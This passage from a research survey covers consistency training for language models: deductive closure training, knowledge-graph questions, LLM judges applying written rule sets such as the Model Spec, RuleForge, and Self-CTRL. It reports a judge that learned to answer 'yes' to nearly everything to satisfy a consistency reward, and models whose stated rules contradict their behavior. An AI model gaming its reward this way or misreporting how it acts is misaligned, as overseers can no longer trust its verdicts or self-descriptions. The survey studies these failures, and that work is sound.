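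They also tested the unsupervised versions on 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite labels, such as "Zendaya was raised in the US" and "Zendaya was raised in Scotland". They report how often the model accepted both claims, how often it got both right, and its accuracy. The other two columns in the table below follow from those figures.

| | Both accepted (%) | Both rejected (%) | Both right (%) | Both wrong (%) |
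|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 34.4 | 18.4 | 36.8 | 10.4 |
| Seeds only | 20.4 | 28.8 | 47.6 | 3.2 |
| Contradictions added | 12.0 | 36.8 | 47.6 | 3.6 |
| Implications and contradictions added | 19.2 | 27.6 | 49.6 | 3.6 |

Accepting both claims is a contradiction, and training made this much rarer. Much of the improvement came from rejecting both claims more often. Rejecting both is not necessarily a contradiction (someone could grow up in France), but one of the two answers is still wrong. Adding only contradictions gave the lowest rate of accepting both claims but no more correct pairs than the seeds alone, so most of that gain looks like a milder form of trivial consistency.

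In a further experiment, the model was trained on statements related to each of the 1,371 test claims, written without using the claims' labels, and reached 84.5% accuracy. Adding implications and contradictions lowered accuracy to 80.3%, but double-checking them raised it to 85.5%. A solver-style method that applied generated implications and contradictions when answering, without any training, reached 77.7%. Using the model's own reasoning for training therefore gave higher accuracy than using it to correct answers, though the trained model also had the related statements to learn from.

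The second data set, MQuAKE, contains invented news and questions that combine it with older knowledge. For example, news of a new prime minister also changes who the prime minister's spouse is. A second prompt instructed the model to list related facts before drawing consequences, and the last row adds those consequences.

| Accuracy (%) | 10 new facts | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
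| MeLLo, which stores facts outside the model | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| Closure training, plain consequences | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Closure training, both kinds | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

The scores in the first column are imprecise because ten facts come with only 30 questions. Closure training scored several times as high as ordinary fine-tuning, but with 1,000 facts it still failed on about 85% of the questions.

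Only about a third of the generated consequences followed strictly from the seed facts, although most were plausible. For example, from the invented seed fact that the basketball player Chauncey Billups is associated with pesäpallo, a Finnish sport, the model generated the claim that he was born in Finland. Fine-tuning would teach this guess with the same confidence as the trusted seed fact.

The third test was the mother-and-child problem from the start of this section. Closure training raised accuracy on the reversed questions from 2.2% to 48.3%, but lowered it in the trained direction from 95.3% to 87.9%. For pairs of a person and a description, such as Olaf Scholz and "the ninth Chancellor of Germany", accuracy on the reversed questions rose only from about 3% to between 11% and 16%. The general-purpose prompt produced the reversal for only 22% of the parent sentences and 6% of those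 that begin with a person and end with a description.

### Questions built from a knowledge graph

A *knowledge graph* is a database of triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Thomas Mann | award winner | Nobel Prize in Literature". In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) used three such graphs to build yes/no questions. For each question, a program searches outwards from the subject, selects about 1,000 tokens of relevant triples and puts them in the prompt.

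| Form | How they build it | "Yes" is right if |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | One triple, p | p is in the prompt |
| "Not" | p with its object replaced by a wrong one | never |
| "And" | Two triples joined by "and" | both are in the prompt |
| "Or" | Two triples joined by "or" | at least one is in the prompt |

The "not" questions swap in a false answer instead of adding the word "not". For example, the opposite of "Vietnam's capital is Hanoi" is "Vietnam's capital is Sorkh Qaleh", a place in Iran. This is a useful test of whether a model can tell a true triple from a false one, but a model that ignored the word "not" would pass. The implication-trained LoCo-LM seems to have ignored it.

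Consistency measures whether the model's answers to related questions agree logically. A simple pair passes if the model gives opposite answers to the true and altered versions. An "and" question passes if the model answers "yes" exactly when it answers "yes" to both parts, and an "or" question passes if it answers "yes" exactly when it answers "yes" to at least one part. Llama-2-7B failed one "and" question by answering "yes" when asked whether Brazil takes part in artistic gymnastics and the 2012 Olympics included the sport, but "no" when asked about Brazil separately.

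Correct answers can't conflict, so Ghosh and colleagues train only for accuracy. They use ordinary fine-tuning on 4,000 questions from the Freebase graph, 1,000 of each form. The table shows scores on new Freebase questions before and after training.

| | | Simple | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Accuracy | 0.90 → 0.93 | 0.61 → 0.93 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| | Consistency | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.97 |
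| Llama-2-7B | Accuracy | 0.87 → 0.97 | 0.39 → 0.87 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| | Consistency | 0.76 → 0.94 | 0.47 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | Accuracy | 0.82 → 0.98 | 0.45 → 0.83 | 0.73 → 0.94 |
| | Consistency | 0.66 → 0.96 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.91 → 0.90 |

Across all three graphs, average accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.88 and average consistency from 0.74 to 0.88. Two of the graphs supplied no training questions, so the skill carried over to new facts. These figures may overstate what any one model can do, because they come from whichever training checkpoint did best on each graph and question form.

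A model can be perfectly consistent on "or" and "and" by always answering "yes". If each part is true half the time, its accuracy will be 0.75 on "or" and 0.25 on "and". The untrained Llama-2-7B scored 0.75 and 0.26 on a second graph, NELL, which suggests that it was doing something close to this. Some of the drops in "or" consistency therefore don't mean that the model got worse. On NELL, training lowered Gemma-2B's consistency on "or" from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised its accuracy from 0.75 to 0.88. Llama-2-13B's "or" consistency of 0.97 on Freebase comes with an accuracy of only 0.76, about what always answering "yes" would achieve.

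### Question forms that were not in the training

Ghosh and colleagues also tested two types of nested question that were not in the training data, "p or both q and r" and "p and either q or r". Across three models and two graphs, accuracy rose in 11 of 12 cases. Consistency rose in six cases, including all four for Llama-2-13B, and fell in the other six, all from the two smaller models. Learning the three basic forms therefore improved accuracy on nested questions more reliably than it improved consistency.

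Training on the basic forms helped a great deal with chains such as "Oceania contains New Zealand, and New Zealand contains Auckland" (paraphrased), which should get the same answer as "Oceania contains Auckland". Llama-2-13B's consistency on these rose from 0.73 to 0.91. Training helped less with "there exists" questions and their negations, where the same model's consistency rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Adding examples of both kinds to the training raised the scores to 0.94 on chains and 0.88 on "there exists" questions. The usual danger with consistency scores is that they can rise much more than accuracy. Without those examples, Gemma-2B's consistency on "there exists" questions rose from 0.00 to 0.80, while its accuracy rose only from 0.50 to 0.57.

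These experiments mostly test how well a model looks things up in the prompt. Without the triples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B scored 0.51 on accuracy and 0.03 on consistency for simple Freebase questions, so it gave nearly every true fact and its altered version the same answer. Adding the triples raised its consistency to 0.77 before any training.

Larger models can do this kind of lookup when instructed to. Telling Llama-2-70B to answer "yes" when the fact is in the context and "no" otherwise raised its consistency on simple questions from 0.53 to 0.99, and the same instruction raised GPT-4o's from 0.91 to 0.98. It made both smaller Llama models worse. Current models probably don't need fine-tuning for simple questions, but GPT-4o without special instructions scored only 0.81 and 0.87 on the nested forms.

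With fine-tuning, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B improved slightly on a science exam, but their accuracy on two general tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, fell with each further pass through the data. Ghosh and colleagues recommend stopping after a few passes.

### What each method needs, and what neither source settles

Deductive closure training can start from only twenty labelled claims, and one version needs no labels. It does need a model that can write valid consequences of a claim, and Llama-2-7B got about a quarter of them wrong. After training, the model answers without any outside source.

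The graph method produces compound questions and their labels automatically, without relying on a model that might generate incorrect implications. But it requires an existing graph that covers the subject (the version of Freebase used has 592,213 triples), and the model still needs the relevant triples in its prompt when it answers. Closure training tries to change what the model remembers, while the graph method teaches it to answer consistently about facts in its prompt.

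They also differ on a statement that the source neither supports nor rules out. Suppose the trusted seed is "a daffodil is a flower" and the statement is "daffodils grow in Peru". Closure training has no label for "unknown". It should generate neither this statement nor its denial, so the model isn't trained on either and will probably keep its old answer. If the model mistakenly lists the statement as an implication and the double-check misses the error, the model is trained to treat it as true. When the model generates its own seed, the search may label the statement according to the model's existing belief.

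The graph method labels the same statement "no" if it isn't among the triples in the prompt. This is a *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything missing as false. It works for a complete train timetable, but a missing triple about daffodils may only mean that nobody added it. The search may also miss a triple that is in the graph. *ClosureBench* (2026) gives each case in three versions, each with a different explicit convention for missing statements, so the right answer to the same question can change between versions.

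Closed-world labels can even conflict with the consistency score. If the prompt doesn't mention Vietnam's capital, "no" is the right answer to both "Vietnam's capital is Hanoi" and "Vietnam's capital is Sorkh Qaleh", but the rule for simple pairs requires opposite answers, so it counts two "no" answers as a contradiction. A third label would avoid the problem. FEVER, a set of claims drawn from Wikipedia that Ghosh and colleagues use as an extra test, has a "not enough information" label, but they kept only the supported and refuted claims.

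## Training a judge to apply a written rule set

Developers who train a model on written rules of conduct, such as "Be warm" or "Do not encourage self-harm", use a judge model to decide whether each answer breaks a rule, and turn its verdicts into rewards. They use a judge because these rules need interpretation, unlike a logical rule such as "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal", which a program can check against a set of true/false answers.

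### How written rules become rewards

The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its two phases. In the first phase, a model answers harmful requests, a copy of the model criticises each answer against one rule drawn at random from a list, and the original model rewrites the answer. After several rounds, each with a new rule, the developer fine-tunes the model on the rewritten answers. In the second phase, the model writes two answers to each request, and a judge picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn rule. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the model towards the preferred answers.

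Other developers check each answer against many rules, one at a time, and combine the verdicts. In a simple version, an answer scores 1 if the judge finds no violations and 0 otherwise.

Both methods train the model to agree with the judge's reading of the rules, which may differ from what the developer meant. The experiments below test the judge, while tests such as SpecEval, covered in the next section, measure whether a model follows its developer's rules.

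### One rule, several readings

Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, can support opposite decisions. He et al. gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator under Asimov's Three Laws. Passengers had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple then asked for the lobby. GPT-4 kept the doors shut to protect them. After a message that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that more confinement would do more harm than good.

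He and colleagues then measured how often judges disagree. They used 56 rules adapted from a 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, real chatbot conversations, and five open-weight judges with 27 to 70 billion parameters. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge disagreed on more than 85% of the conversations.

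The five judges count as disagreeing if even one dissents, so if each independently gave an unusual verdict 13% of the time, they would disagree on half of the conversations. Disagreement on 85% would require a rate of about 32% per judge, which is very high for a question about compliance.

Part of the disagreement comes from how broadly a judge reads a rule. "Minimize harm" may cover only physical harm, or also harm to feelings and reputations. When a narrow and a broad reading gave opposite verdicts, all five judges chose the broad one more often on average, though by different margins. Most of them read a few rules narrowly. Changing the judge can therefore change what a model learns from the same rules.

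One way to reduce disagreement between judges is to tell them how to interpret the rules. He et al. wrote 12 instructions based on principles that courts use, such as following a rule's literal text or its purpose. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for yes/no verdicts is 0 when all judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. On the five most disputed rules, judges without instructions disagreed the most or nearly the most. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule, and only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

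The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. A single judge applied all 12 instructions, giving 12 verdicts per conversation, and a smaller model proposed new wordings to bring the verdicts closer together. The table paraphrases the rules and gives the average entropy of the verdicts on 5,000 new conversations. One dissent among 12 verdicts gives an entropy of 0.41.

| The answer must originally | After rewriting, it must | Entropy before | After |
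|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, reputation, property and so on | not infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
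| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The judge's verdicts agree far more often under the new versions of the rules, but the first three now require less. A soup recipe doesn't discourage torture, so a strict reader could say it breaks the original first rule, but every reader can agree that it satisfies the new one because it doesn't promote torture. Some of the improvement may therefore come from turning duties into prohibitions that almost any ordinary answer satisfies. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that better agreement doesn't guarantee that a rule still means what its author intended.

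### One judge, two verdicts

Even a single judge may contradict itself about a rule, depending on whether it sees the rule alone or in a list. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The answer gives a dose and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, judged that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violations when the rule appeared in a list of 57. Under the simple reward above, the answer would earn 0 if the judge checked each rule separately and 1 if it checked the whole list at once.

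The 57 rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. Liao and colleagues tested six judges on 500 scenarios, each with a user's request and a model's answer. A judge could reply "yes" (the answer breaks a rule), "no" or "unsure", which count as 1, 0 and ½. The researchers repeated every call five times because a judge's verdict can vary between calls.

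Let $Y_C(s)$ be the verdict on scenario $s$ when the judge sees the whole rule set $C$, and $Y_{c_i}(s)$ its verdict when it sees only rule $c_i$. The judge is inconsistent on that scenario if

$$Y_C(s)\neq\max_{c_i\in C}Y_{c_i}(s)$$

The right-hand side is the strictest verdict on any single rule. If 56 separate checks return "no" and one returns "yes", the verdict on the whole set should be "yes". The *inconsistency rate* is the share of scenarios where the two sides differ. Depending on the judge, it was roughly 10 to 30% for random pairs of rules and rose to 40 to 80% for all 57 rules.

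Almost none of the inconsistency comes from judges combining their findings badly. In one version of the test, the judge had to write down a verdict on every rule before giving its overall verdict, and the overall verdict nearly always matched the list. The judge must therefore be giving different verdicts on individual rules when it lists them than when it checks each rule separately.

Depending on the judge, 37 to 45 of the 57 rules had a significantly different violation rate in the full list, and nearly all of these rates were lower. Many of the largest drops were for style rules, such as "Be creative" and "Be concise and conversational". But Liao and colleagues also found that the judges were more lenient on rules ranked highest in the Model Spec, including "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm". At least four rules had higher violation rates in the full list for one or more judges.

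The Model Spec has no answer key, so the separate verdicts may not be the correct ones, as the word "leniency" suggests they are. They look better in some published examples and worse in others. In one where the separate verdict looks better, a woman who feels "a bit buzzed" is in a car with her drunker husband at the wheel, and the answer urges her to take over the driving. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, found that this encouraged illegal behavior when it checked the rule separately, but when it checked the full list, it wrote one line on the rule and called the advice safe.

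In another example, a user who feels unreal asks for proof of being alive. The answer suggests several physical tests, including gently touching the back of the throat with a toothbrush handle, and recommends seeing a doctor if the feeling persists. When Gemma-4-31B checked the harm-prevention rule alone, it changed its mind several times before concluding that the throat test broke the rule. When it checked the rule as part of the full list, it found no violation, which seems at least as reasonable.

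Liao and colleagues attribute the shift to the way surrounding rules change a judge's interpretation of each rule. A simpler explanation is that a judge with 57 rules to check reasons less about each one. Gemma's reasoning about the full set averaged about 1,600 tokens, or 28 per rule. In the driving example, the published line about the rule mentions no other rule. Asking about one rule may also make the judge more likely to assume that it matters here. One judge's reasoning included a remark that the set contained only one rule, made while the judge was leaning towards "yes". To separate these explanations, one could show the judge all 57 rules and ask for a verdict on just one.

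### Whether false alarms explain the rise

The inconsistency rate compares one verdict with the strictest of up to 57 others, so small errors can add up. As an illustration that is not from the paper, suppose an answer breaks no rules and the judge correctly returns "no" for the full set, but each separate check wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then about 4% with two rules and 1 − 0.98⁵⁷ ≈ 68% with 57. Separate checks that are right 98% of the time could therefore produce an inconsistency rate within the reported range.

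This simple version doesn't fit the whole curve, because the reported rates for two rules are well above 4%. But the risk of a false alarm probably differs between rules. "Be creative" and "Highlight possible misalignments" could plausibly cause many false alarms, while a rule about sexual content involving minors could plausibly cause almost none.

Liao and colleagues check for random variation in two ways. They measure how often two runs of the same procedure disagree, as a baseline for noise. They also recompute the inconsistency rate using the median of the five verdicts on each question, so that a rule counts as broken only if it is broken in at least three of them. The table compares their findings with what a 2% false-alarm rate would produce for 57 rules.

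| | Inconsistency rate | Noise baseline | Rate using medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that vary between runs | 68% | 22% | 0.4% |
| False alarms that recur in every run | 68% | 0% | 68% |
| Reported | 40–80% | low, fairly constant | close to the ordinary rate |

The checks therefore rule out random false alarms as the main cause, but not recurring ones. A judge might always treat a confident factual answer as breaking the rule "Express uncertainty". Such errors would appear in all five runs, and neither check would catch them. To rule them out, people would have to label a sample of the reported violations.

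The comparison of individual rules is stronger evidence that the list changes the judge's verdicts, because it involves no maximum and errors can't add up in the same way. The rise with the size of the rule set is weaker evidence, because a longer list would give the judge more real violations to miss even if it missed the same share at every length.

Simplifying the rules may also have affected the results, because it can remove the explanation that makes a rule's meaning clear. One of the rules reads, in full, "No other objectives". Liao and colleagues argue that a judge that struggles with a simple rule set will struggle more with a real one. This may well be true when the real set has more rules and more interactions between them, but its individual rules could be easier to apply if they are better explained.

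### Asking for a rule-by-rule check

The easiest way to make a judge more consistent is to change its prompt. Liao and colleagues tried three prompts. In the plain one, they asked the judge only whether the answer broke any rule. In the second, they encouraged it to go through the rules one by one before deciding. In the third, they required a written verdict on every rule.

| Inconsistency rate | Plain | Encouraged | Required |
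|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.751 | 0.724 | 0.656 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.720 | 0.663 | 0.720 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.628 | 0.512 | 0.472 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.442 | 0.382 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.436 | 0.412 | 0.400 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.586 | 0.584 | 0.615 |

Requiring a written list helped three judges, made two worse and left Gemma unchanged. Encouraging a rule-by-rule check lowered the rate for all six compared with the plain prompt, although only three of the differences were statistically significant. Encouraging the check seems the safer choice for an untested judge, but no combination brought the rate below 0.38.

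### Training the full verdict to match the single ones

Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B so that its verdicts on the full rule set would match its verdicts on single rules. They note that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid, and they think the important thing is that the developer makes the choice openly.

A first attempt with ordinary fine-tuning on consistent examples failed. These examples were hard to collect because the judges seldom produced any, and the trained models did poorly on new scenarios. The main experiment uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes eight responses to each scenario, and training makes those that score better than the rest more likely.

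The targets come from the untrained model. Before training, it judges every rule separately, twice per scenario. Let $P_i^{\neg\text{yes}}$ be the share of the two verdicts on rule $i$ that are not "yes", and $P_i^{\text{no}}$ the share that are "no". If the checks are independent, these shares give an estimated probability for each possible strictest verdict, and the reward for a full-set verdict is its probability:

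$$r=\begin{cases}1-\prod_i P_i^{\neg\text{yes}} & \text{for "yes"}\\[2pt] \prod_i P_i^{\neg\text{yes}}-\prod_i P_i^{\text{no}} & \text{for "unsure"}\\[2pt] \prod_i P_i^{\text{no}} & \text{for "no"}\end{cases}$$

Suppose 55 rules got "no" twice, one got "yes" and "no", and one got "unsure" and "no". The first product is 0.5 and the second is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. "Yes" therefore gets 0.5, and "unsure" and "no" get 0.25 each.

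False alarms also distort this reward. With the 2% false-alarm rate from the earlier calculation, a "yes" verdict on an answer that breaks no rules would earn 0.68 on average and the correct "no" would earn 0.32, so training would teach the judge to report violations that don't exist.

The judge earns a smaller bonus for a complete list of verdicts on individual rules, and another for an overall verdict that matches the list. The training prompt tells the judge to disregard any rule that another rule overrides, but the rewards count every rule. A judge could therefore lose reward for correctly disregarding an overridden rule.

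Training on the full set might also change the verdicts on single rules, because the same parameters produce both. These changes would earn no extra consistency reward, since the targets are frozen. To discourage such changes, Liao and colleagues add a penalty to the loss. They replay the untrained model's responses to single-rule questions and compare the trained and untrained models' next-token probabilities at every position. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained model from the untrained one, which is large when the trained model gives a low probability to a token that the untrained model would probably have written. They switch off GRPO's usual penalty, which would have limited changes to the full-set verdicts.

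On 500 new scenarios, Gemma's inconsistency rate fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The same recipe substantially lowered the rate for Qwen3-8B, a smaller model. The table shows how often each model's verdicts changed.

| Verdicts that changed (%) | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| On single rules | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Strictest single-rule verdict | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| On the full set | 36.4 | 81.6 |

For Gemma, the safeguard seems to have worked. Its verdicts on the full set of rules changed about ten times as often as its verdicts on single rules, and some of the single-rule changes were probably ordinary variation between runs. Gemma still used all three verdicts on the full set, and its reasoning grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200. Liao and colleagues also observed that it examined each rule in more depth.

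Qwen's improvement in consistency is mostly trivial, because after training it answered "yes" to almost every scenario when it saw the full rule set. The penalty kept its single-rule verdicts varied, but the overall verdict became nearly useless. A judge that always reports a violation gives every answer the same reward, so a model can't learn from it.

Qwen could do this because "yes" is usually the strictest of 57 verdicts. The same is probably true for Gemma. Before training, Gemma's verdicts were inconsistent on about 71% of the scenarios, and Liao and colleagues attribute almost all such cases to leniency. If at least one separate check returned "yes" in nearly all of these cases, a judge that answered "yes" to everything would be inconsistent on at most about 29% of the scenarios. That is lower than the trained Gemma's 37.5%, although Gemma is clearly the better judge.

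*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another method of training in the same direction, in which a judge that scores several criteria at once learns to reproduce the reasoning it gives when it sees each criterion alone. This improved consistency across data sets, model families and scoring formats. Like the Gemma experiment, this method relies on the assumption that the separate verdicts are better. Liao and colleagues cite some evidence for this from RubricEval, an instruction-following benchmark on which separate calls gave better results than joint ones. The same may not hold for broader rules such as "Love humanity".

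Liao and colleagues did not use the trained judge to train another model, so it remains unknown whether a more consistent judge produces a better-behaved model or only one that avoids more of what the judge flags as violations.

### RuleForge rewrites the rules

The alternative is to leave the judge unchanged and rewrite the rule set. RuleForge extends the rewriting method of He and colleagues from single rules to all 57 at once. One model looks for scenarios on which different readings of the rules give different verdicts. Another amends the rules to reduce the disagreement, with a penalty for departing from their original intent. The aim is

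$$C^*=\arg\min_{C}\left[\max_{s}\mathrm{Amb}_C(s)+\lambda\,\Omega(C)\right]$$

where $\mathrm{Amb}_C(s)$ is the entropy of the verdicts on scenario $s$, $\Omega(C)$ measures the departure from the original intent, and $\lambda$ sets how much that departure matters. In practice, the program averages the entropy over a set of hard scenarios instead of using only the worst. Gemma-4-31B filled every role, with 12 reading instructions providing the different readings. The amending model could also write *meta-rules*, which define terms or state which rule takes priority.

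Liao and colleagues ran RuleForge ten times and kept the two rule sets that scored best during the runs. They then tested both sets on 500 new scenarios. Gemma went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% of the scenarios with one set and 21.4% with the other, and from consistent to inconsistent on 4.0% with each. The net gains are about 14 and 17 percentage points. If Gemma's inconsistency rate started near the 0.72 measured in the prompting test, it was still inconsistent on more than half of the scenarios.

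Both new rule sets contain meta-rules that rank the rules and exempt some of them in certain cases. Liao and colleagues suggest that the meta-rules spell out a ranking the judge would otherwise apply implicitly. The meta-rules could also make the separate checks more lenient, because the judge sees them during those checks too. For example, an exemption for short factual questions could stop a separate check from flagging every plain answer as uncreative. That would close the gap between the two kinds of verdict by changing the separate checks, whereas Gemma's training changed the other kind of verdict.

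RuleForge aims to reduce disagreement between readings, so its rule sets could be clear without being what the developer wants. Liao and colleagues say people should check every rule set it produces. A later section covers the further problem of rules that are themselves wrong, including false logical rules.

### Reading rules together and ranking them

Courts usually read a provision in the context of the rest of the law. Liao and colleagues cite two principles of American legal interpretation: read a text as a whole, and interpret its provisions so that they are compatible. On this view, a judge that interprets a rule differently in context than in isolation may be applying it correctly.

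Two rules in the simplified Model Spec show why context matters. One says that no topic is off limits, and the other forbids information hazards. If a judge reads each rule alone, refusing to explain how to make a poison breaks the first, and explaining it fully breaks the second. Neither response can pass if any single violation counts against it. A sensible reader would let the second rule limit the first, but the inconsistency measure would count that reading as an error.

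Liao and colleagues accept that rules interact, but they object that judges currently settle these interactions in their own reasoning, where developers may not notice. A judge may give a rule less weight because of the other rules around it, even if the developer intended the rule as absolute. Laws often state their priorities. The Supremacy Clause of the U.S. Constitution, for example, puts federal law above conflicting state law. Liao and colleagues argue that whoever writes a rule set should likewise decide which rules override others and write it down, especially when some rules must never be overridden.

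Written priorities can't settle every case, and legal principles of interpretation can conflict. *Traditional and Computational Canons* reports an experiment on 180 disputes in which a judge had favored one such principle over another. About 2,400 lawyers and 4,500 other people interpreted the disputed words. In a typical case, about three-quarters of them agreed on one reading, and the courts had chosen that reading in four out of five cases. People seem to share some sense of which principle should take priority. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with the five judges that He and colleagues tested.

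Liao and colleagues also tested whether telling the judge each rule's priority reduces inconsistency. The original Model Spec assigns each rule to one of five levels of authority, from "root" rules that no user or developer can override down to "guideline" defaults. The researchers added these levels to the prompt, explained what they mean, and showed the judge any higher-ranking rules during the separate checks. Inconsistency fell significantly for Gemma, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, rose significantly for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku, and did not change significantly for Olmo.

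They then counted a missed violation only if it involved one of the 20 root rules, so that a judge could ignore lower rules without penalty. A full-set verdict stricter than every separate verdict still counted as inconsistent. All six judges remained inconsistent on at least a fifth of the scenarios. Recurring false alarms could explain some of this inconsistency, because errors can still add up over 20 separate checks. The estimate is also incomplete, because the 500 scenarios contain almost no violations of some root rules.

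## Training a model to act on the rules it states

Developers wrote the rules in the previous section, but a model can also break rules that it states itself. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four models how they handle each of 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them such requests in separate conversations. DeepSeek-V3.1 stated that it refuses all requests for religious proselytizing, then refused none of them. On average, behavior matched the stated rule 24.5% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B and 80% of the time for o4-mini. (The second figure leaves out 13 categories in which o4-mini gave no rule clear enough to test.)

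These scores mostly measure how often a model refuses. The audit predicted a refusal for every request in its main harmful set, whatever kind of rule the model had stated. All 14,072 violations come from that set, so a model that refused everything would have had none there.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train a model to make its stated rules and its behavior agree. They use the general consistency objective from the first section, with a rule as one of the two answers.

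### Sampling the rule and the behavior separately

Each training example has two prompts. One asks the model to describe how it handles a class of requests, such as those that invoke discrimination, and the other is a specific request of that kind. The model answers each prompt without seeing its answer to the other. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct stated that it would not respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, but it complied when a user asked it, in a separate prompt, to argue that non-Western thinkers should be ignored.

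An agreement score φ is high when the rule fits the behavior. Reinforcement learning can raise it by changing the rule, the behavior or both:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rule}}$$

With λ = 1, the model learns to refuse the request about non-Western thinkers, and with λ = 0, it learns to state a rule that permits the argument. With λ = 0.5, both its response and its stated rule can change. The daffodil example posed the same choice, because the implication alone did not determine which of the two answers was wrong. Here the developer makes the choice by setting λ, but the same value applies to all the examples.

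The training algorithm is a version of GRPO, which Liao and colleagues used to train their judge. In the conduct experiment described below, the model writes eight candidate rules and eight candidate responses at each step. φ compares each candidate rule with the model's most probable response, and each candidate response with the model's most probable rule. When only the rules or only the responses are being trained, a penalty discourages changes to the other.

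Using a single reference saves computation but hides variation. If a model refuses a request 60% of the time and complies 40%, a rule that predicts refusal may get the maximum score. Pres and colleagues note that averaging over all the pairs would better reflect the model's whole range of behavior. They also expect the method to miss behaviors too rare to appear during training.

### Biased coins

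Agreement between a model's stated rule and its behavior is easiest to score when the rule is a number. In the first experiment, the model learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it to write out flips for all 100 coins, but to state the probability for only 50. Self-CTRL then trained it to state the probability for 40 more, using only its own flips as evidence. The remaining 10 coins were reserved for testing.

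If the model's flips contain $h$ heads and $t$ tails, stating a probability $p$ earns

$$\phi=\frac{h\ln p+t\ln(1-p)}{h+t}$$

Suppose the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails. Stating a 0.7 probability of heads scores −0.61, stating 0.5 scores −0.69, and stating 0.2 scores −1.19. The best answer is always the frequency of heads in the model's own flips. Stating 0.5 scores −0.69 whatever the mix of heads and tails, so the model gains nothing by being noncommittal.

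The table gives R², which is 1 if the stated probabilities match the target exactly, 0 if they do no better than stating the average for every coin, and negative if they do worse.

| Stated probability compared with | Before | After Self-CTRL | Trained on the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own flips, 40 training coins | −0.23 | 0.65 | |
| True probability, 40 training coins | −0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
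| Own flips, 10 test coins | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| True probability, 10 test coins | | 0.63 | 0.69 |

On the test coins, learning from its own flips helped the model about as much as learning the true probabilities of the other 40 coins, though ten test coins are too few to distinguish the two results, 0.62 and 0.64. On the training coins, learning the true probabilities worked much better. The model's stated probabilities moved towards the true ones only because its flips were already close to them, and a model with the wrong flips would have learned to state the wrong probabilities.

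### Requests from SpecEval

The second experiment uses rules of conduct and takes its requests from an audit of whether models follow their developers' published rules. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) divided documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 requests for each. Each developer's own model then answered the requests and judged the answers. Anthropic's model followed its rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These rates don't estimate how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose the requests to draw out both good and bad responses.

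The wording of a rule can also lower a score. OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm limits the model to generic advice, so the judges failed responses that explained how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues attribute these failures to the rule's wording and think the responses follow its spirit.

Self-CTRL borrows the requests based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, but the constitution plays no part in the reward. The model states its own rules, so this is consistency training without an external rule set. Pres and colleagues sorted 46 principles into ten categories, trained on 756 requests and kept 84 similar ones for validation. They also held out:

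- two whole categories, hate speech and vulnerable audiences, so the model practised neither the rules nor the requests
- two single principles, on avoiding a desire for power and respecting different educational backgrounds, whose categories stayed in the training

Each of these two tests has at most 40 requests, with 20 per principle. Average agreement rose on each test, whether training changed the rules, the behavior or both.

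### A panel made from one model

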